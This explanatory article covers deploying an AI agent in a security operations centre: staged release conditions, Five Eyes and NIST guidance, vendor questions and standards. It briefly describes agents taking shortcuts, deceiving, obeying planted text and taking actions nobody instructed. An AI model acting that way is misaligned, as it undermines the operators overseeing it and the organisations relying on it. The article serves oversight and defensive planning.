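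CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of the main program, but it sent these data updates to everyone at once. It has since introduced staged releases for them. If it had first sent the July file to 1% of the machines that eventually crashed, and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Waiting means customers take longer to get updates that help them recognise new attacks. But these crashes appeared almost immediately, so even a short wait would have helped.

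An agent's mistakes may take time to appear. A wrongly closed alert can stay closed for weeks, so each stage of an agent's release has to last long enough to reveal such failures.

### Releasing the agent in stages

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand them and when to take them back. The example company could use four stages, with conditions like these:

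| Stage | Conditions for advancing | Conditions for retreating |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of 3,000 past alerts | It misses no more real attacks than the analysts did, and every forbidden call fails | Any serious error means a fix and a new test |
| Recommendations on live alerts, with no power to act | Eight weeks without a serious error | It follows planted text, or misses an attack that analysts catch |
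| Isolation of 20 low-risk laptops | Staff notice every staged failure within 10 minutes and reconnect every wrongly isolated laptop within an hour | Any action takes effect outside the limits, or staff miss a staged failure |
| Isolation of all 400 office laptops | The SOC manager renews the permission every six months | The same conditions, or a significant change to the agent |

Testing an agent by replaying recorded incidents takes few resources and can cover rare attacks, but the recording doesn't change in response to the agent's actions. If the agent asks for records that nobody saved, it gets nothing, and if it isolates a machine, the recorded intruder carries on as before. The answers used to grade the agent also come from analysts who may have missed something.

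A security team can test an agent on current telemetry by having it recommend actions on live alerts without permission to carry them out. Analysts should record their own decisions before they see the agent's, or their agreement with it will be poor evidence that it was right.

The trial on 20 laptops adds little to the statistics. If the company's 1,000 weekly alerts are spread evenly over the 400 laptops, those 20 produce about 50 a week and would need more than a year to produce 3,000. The trial does show whether alarms, isolation and reconnection work on machines that people use. Spare laptops in a training room are a safe choice, though testing on them may miss problems that affect salespeople who travel.

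The company should write these conditions down before the trial begins, while nobody has a reason to bend them. Where possible, the gateway should reduce the agent's permissions automatically. If an action takes effect outside the agent's limits, the gateway can immediately restrict the agent to making recommendations, and staff can discuss the cause later. After a model update, the agent can repeat the replay and spend a shorter period only making recommendations.

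Organisations should also have to justify restarting an agent. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the US agencies' practices call for a structured risk assessment and leadership approval before an organisation starts or resumes using an agent. Before a restart, staff should check that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

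### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) published the main official guidance for organisations adopting agents.

The guidance sorts the risks into five groups:

- privilege, when an agent has more access than it needs or an attacker steals its identity;
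- design and configuration, such as permissions that the system checks only at start-up;
- behaviour, including shortcuts, deception and obedience to planted text;
- structure, when an error spreads between connected agents and tools;
- accountability, when nobody can work out which component caused an action.

The agencies then give recommendations for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. Many are familiar security measures, and the agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing security programmes instead of creating a separate discipline. They also suggest asking whether an agent is necessary, since a company might do better to simplify or abolish a repetitive process than to automate it.

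In the guidance, the agencies say that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real conditions. They think these gaps make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. They therefore advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Until evaluations and standards mature, they advise organisations to expect agents to behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency.

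This doubt applies most strongly to the claim that the agent does its task well. A company can test, much as it tests other software, whether a gateway refuses a call or a laptop reconnects. But the agencies also warn that parts that each work correctly can still cause failures when they interact. The earlier example of a SIEM loading an agent's misguided detection rule is one such failure.

The agencies recommend finding such problems with System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts begin with a loss they want to prevent, map which parts of the system control which others, and ask how each control action could be unsafe, including by being wrong, coming too early or too late, or not happening at all. For the example agent, isolating the laptop is unsafe if staff have not yet copied the only evidence, but failing to isolate it can also be unsafe.

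The guidance doesn't rank its many recommendations, so a small SOC gets little help deciding where to start. It also gives no numerical threshold for low risk, so a company has to set its own, for instance through the staged conditions above.

### Testing a product and questioning its vendor

The Australian Signals Directorate gives more specific advice on buying AI tools for security. It says that vendors' claims, demonstrations and limited testing are not enough, and that organisations should test a tool in their own environment before production use. Its seven steps are to:

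1. test the tool in the organisation's own environment;
2. check that its outputs are accurate, relevant and consistent with the evidence;
3. find out whether staff can act on its recommendations with confidence;
4. try noisy data, incomplete information and malicious activity;
5. test how the SOC works when the tool fails, is compromised or becomes unreliable;
6. watch for declining accuracy as data and threats change;
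7. review the tool's role if it no longer meets the organisation's needs.

For the example agent, noisy data should include the company's own nightly backups, and malicious activity should include planted text. The failure test should cover running out of capacity. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* describes a warning from the five countries' cyber agencies that an attacker can use up an organisation's AI tokens or trigger its rate limits. The agencies advise organisations to reserve capacity for certain tasks, including cyber defence, and advise operators of critical infrastructure to keep manual alternatives ready.

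The Directorate supplies two long lists of questions for vendors. Some of the most useful ask for evidence on a particular claim in the assurance argument:

- **Performance:** Which security outcomes does the product measurably improve, and do the figures come from real operations?
- **Limits:** Which technical controls define where the AI can't operate?
- **Detection:** Can the vendor demonstrate how staff would reconstruct the AI's inputs, decisions and outputs after an incident?
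- **Recovery:** Can the organisation isolate the AI or return to an earlier version without disrupting its core security functions?

Vendors can answer most questions about trusting a security agent with a reassuring sentence, so a buyer should ask for the test behind each answer. For example, a vendor that says its agent can't act on servers should let the buyer send the agent a hundred requests to do so.

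The Directorate also asks which features work today, which are only planned, and what the product depends on, including third-party models. These dependencies matter because a supplier may have replaced a model after the product passed every test with it.

### What standards can add

As of December 2026, a company can't settle these questions by buying a certified agent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has several projects on agents, but most are unfinished. NIST documents now call AI "super intelligence", following a September 2026 executive order on federal terminology.

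The key practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to those that deploy them. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed it to take. This excludes harm from prompt injection, one of the main concerns for a SOC. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the practices for leaving victims exposed.

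NIST has also published ten principles for managing agents' identities. Every agent should have its own accountable identity, minimal and revocable access, and a record it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology don't yet meet all ten principles, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. A detailed practice guide is still to come.

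Other work is at an earlier stage. NIST lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as "proposed use cases" for a set of adapted security controls. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents, which is open for comment until 18 December. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to update its incident-response guidance and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions.

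The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has a finished standard, EN 304 223, that sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems from design to disposal, including threat assessment, supply-chain security, testing and monitoring. The standard covers AI systems in general, so it doesn't set limits for an agent that isolates laptops.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. The ten risks include hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges and failures that spread between agents. The list helps a team plan its tests, but it isn't a standard that a product can formally meet.

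| Document | What following it shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | The organisation has prepared to stop and report an agent that exceeds its task | That the agent resists planted text |
| NIST identity principles | The organisation can trace and revoke the agent's access | That the agent uses its access wisely |
| NIST draft attack classification | Testers use a common vocabulary | That any defence works |
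| ETSI EN 304 223 | The supplier or operator follows baseline security practices | That the agent makes good decisions, or that a particular gateway holds |
| OWASP list | The team has considered ten known kinds of risk | How often an attack succeeds |

Conformity is still useful, because a supplier that can't list its components or explain its logging is unlikely to have tested anything harder. But it is mostly evidence of how people built and manage the agent, so the buyer has to test the agent on the buyer's own network, with the permissions the agent will have there.

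### The pressure to act at machine speed

Waiting for better evidence is also risky. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in November 2026 that it had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used agent-based tools, including attacks on federal agencies and critical infrastructure. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) points out that an intrusion can now go from first access to data theft in minutes, too fast for people to respond to on their own.

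In June 2026, the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). The warning supports faster defence, but it also means that evidence about an agent's safety can go out of date just as quickly.

Attackers can let their agents break things, while defenders have to keep the business running. Chismon calls this imbalance an "inconvenient truth" and therefore advises defenders not to imitate attackers. The NCSC has produced a framework for estimating the risk of each defensive action, so that organisations can automate the safest ones first. The safest actions often involve advising a person instead of changing a system.

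Starting with an agent that only gives advice is sensible, but advice won't stop a ten-minute theft if the analyst takes half an hour to respond. This is a strong argument for letting the agent isolate an ordinary laptop without waiting for approval.

The need for speed is a weaker argument for leaving the decision to an agent than for automating it. If a simple rule reliably identifies the attack, a playbook can isolate the laptop just as quickly while the agent investigates what else the intruder reached. The agent's judgement adds most when no such rule exists, but its errors are also hardest to predict in those cases.

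Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, suggests reducing what attackers can reach. He points out that an alert may take seconds, while a decision to shut down a production system can take an hour. He proposes removing services, connections and long-lived credentials that nobody can justify keeping. This gives defenders more time without giving an agent more power, although it can't protect the services a company needs to keep open.

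The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) took a middle position in a July notice issued after the Hugging Face attack. It expects agents to become a powerful aid to defenders and encourages organisations to keep adopting them, starting with lower-risk uses and widening their autonomy only as assurance improves. For the example company, the pressure for speed justifies starting the tests now and moving quickly through the stages when the results are good, but not skipping the gateway test, which may take an afternoon, or giving the agent access to servers because it has done well with laptops.
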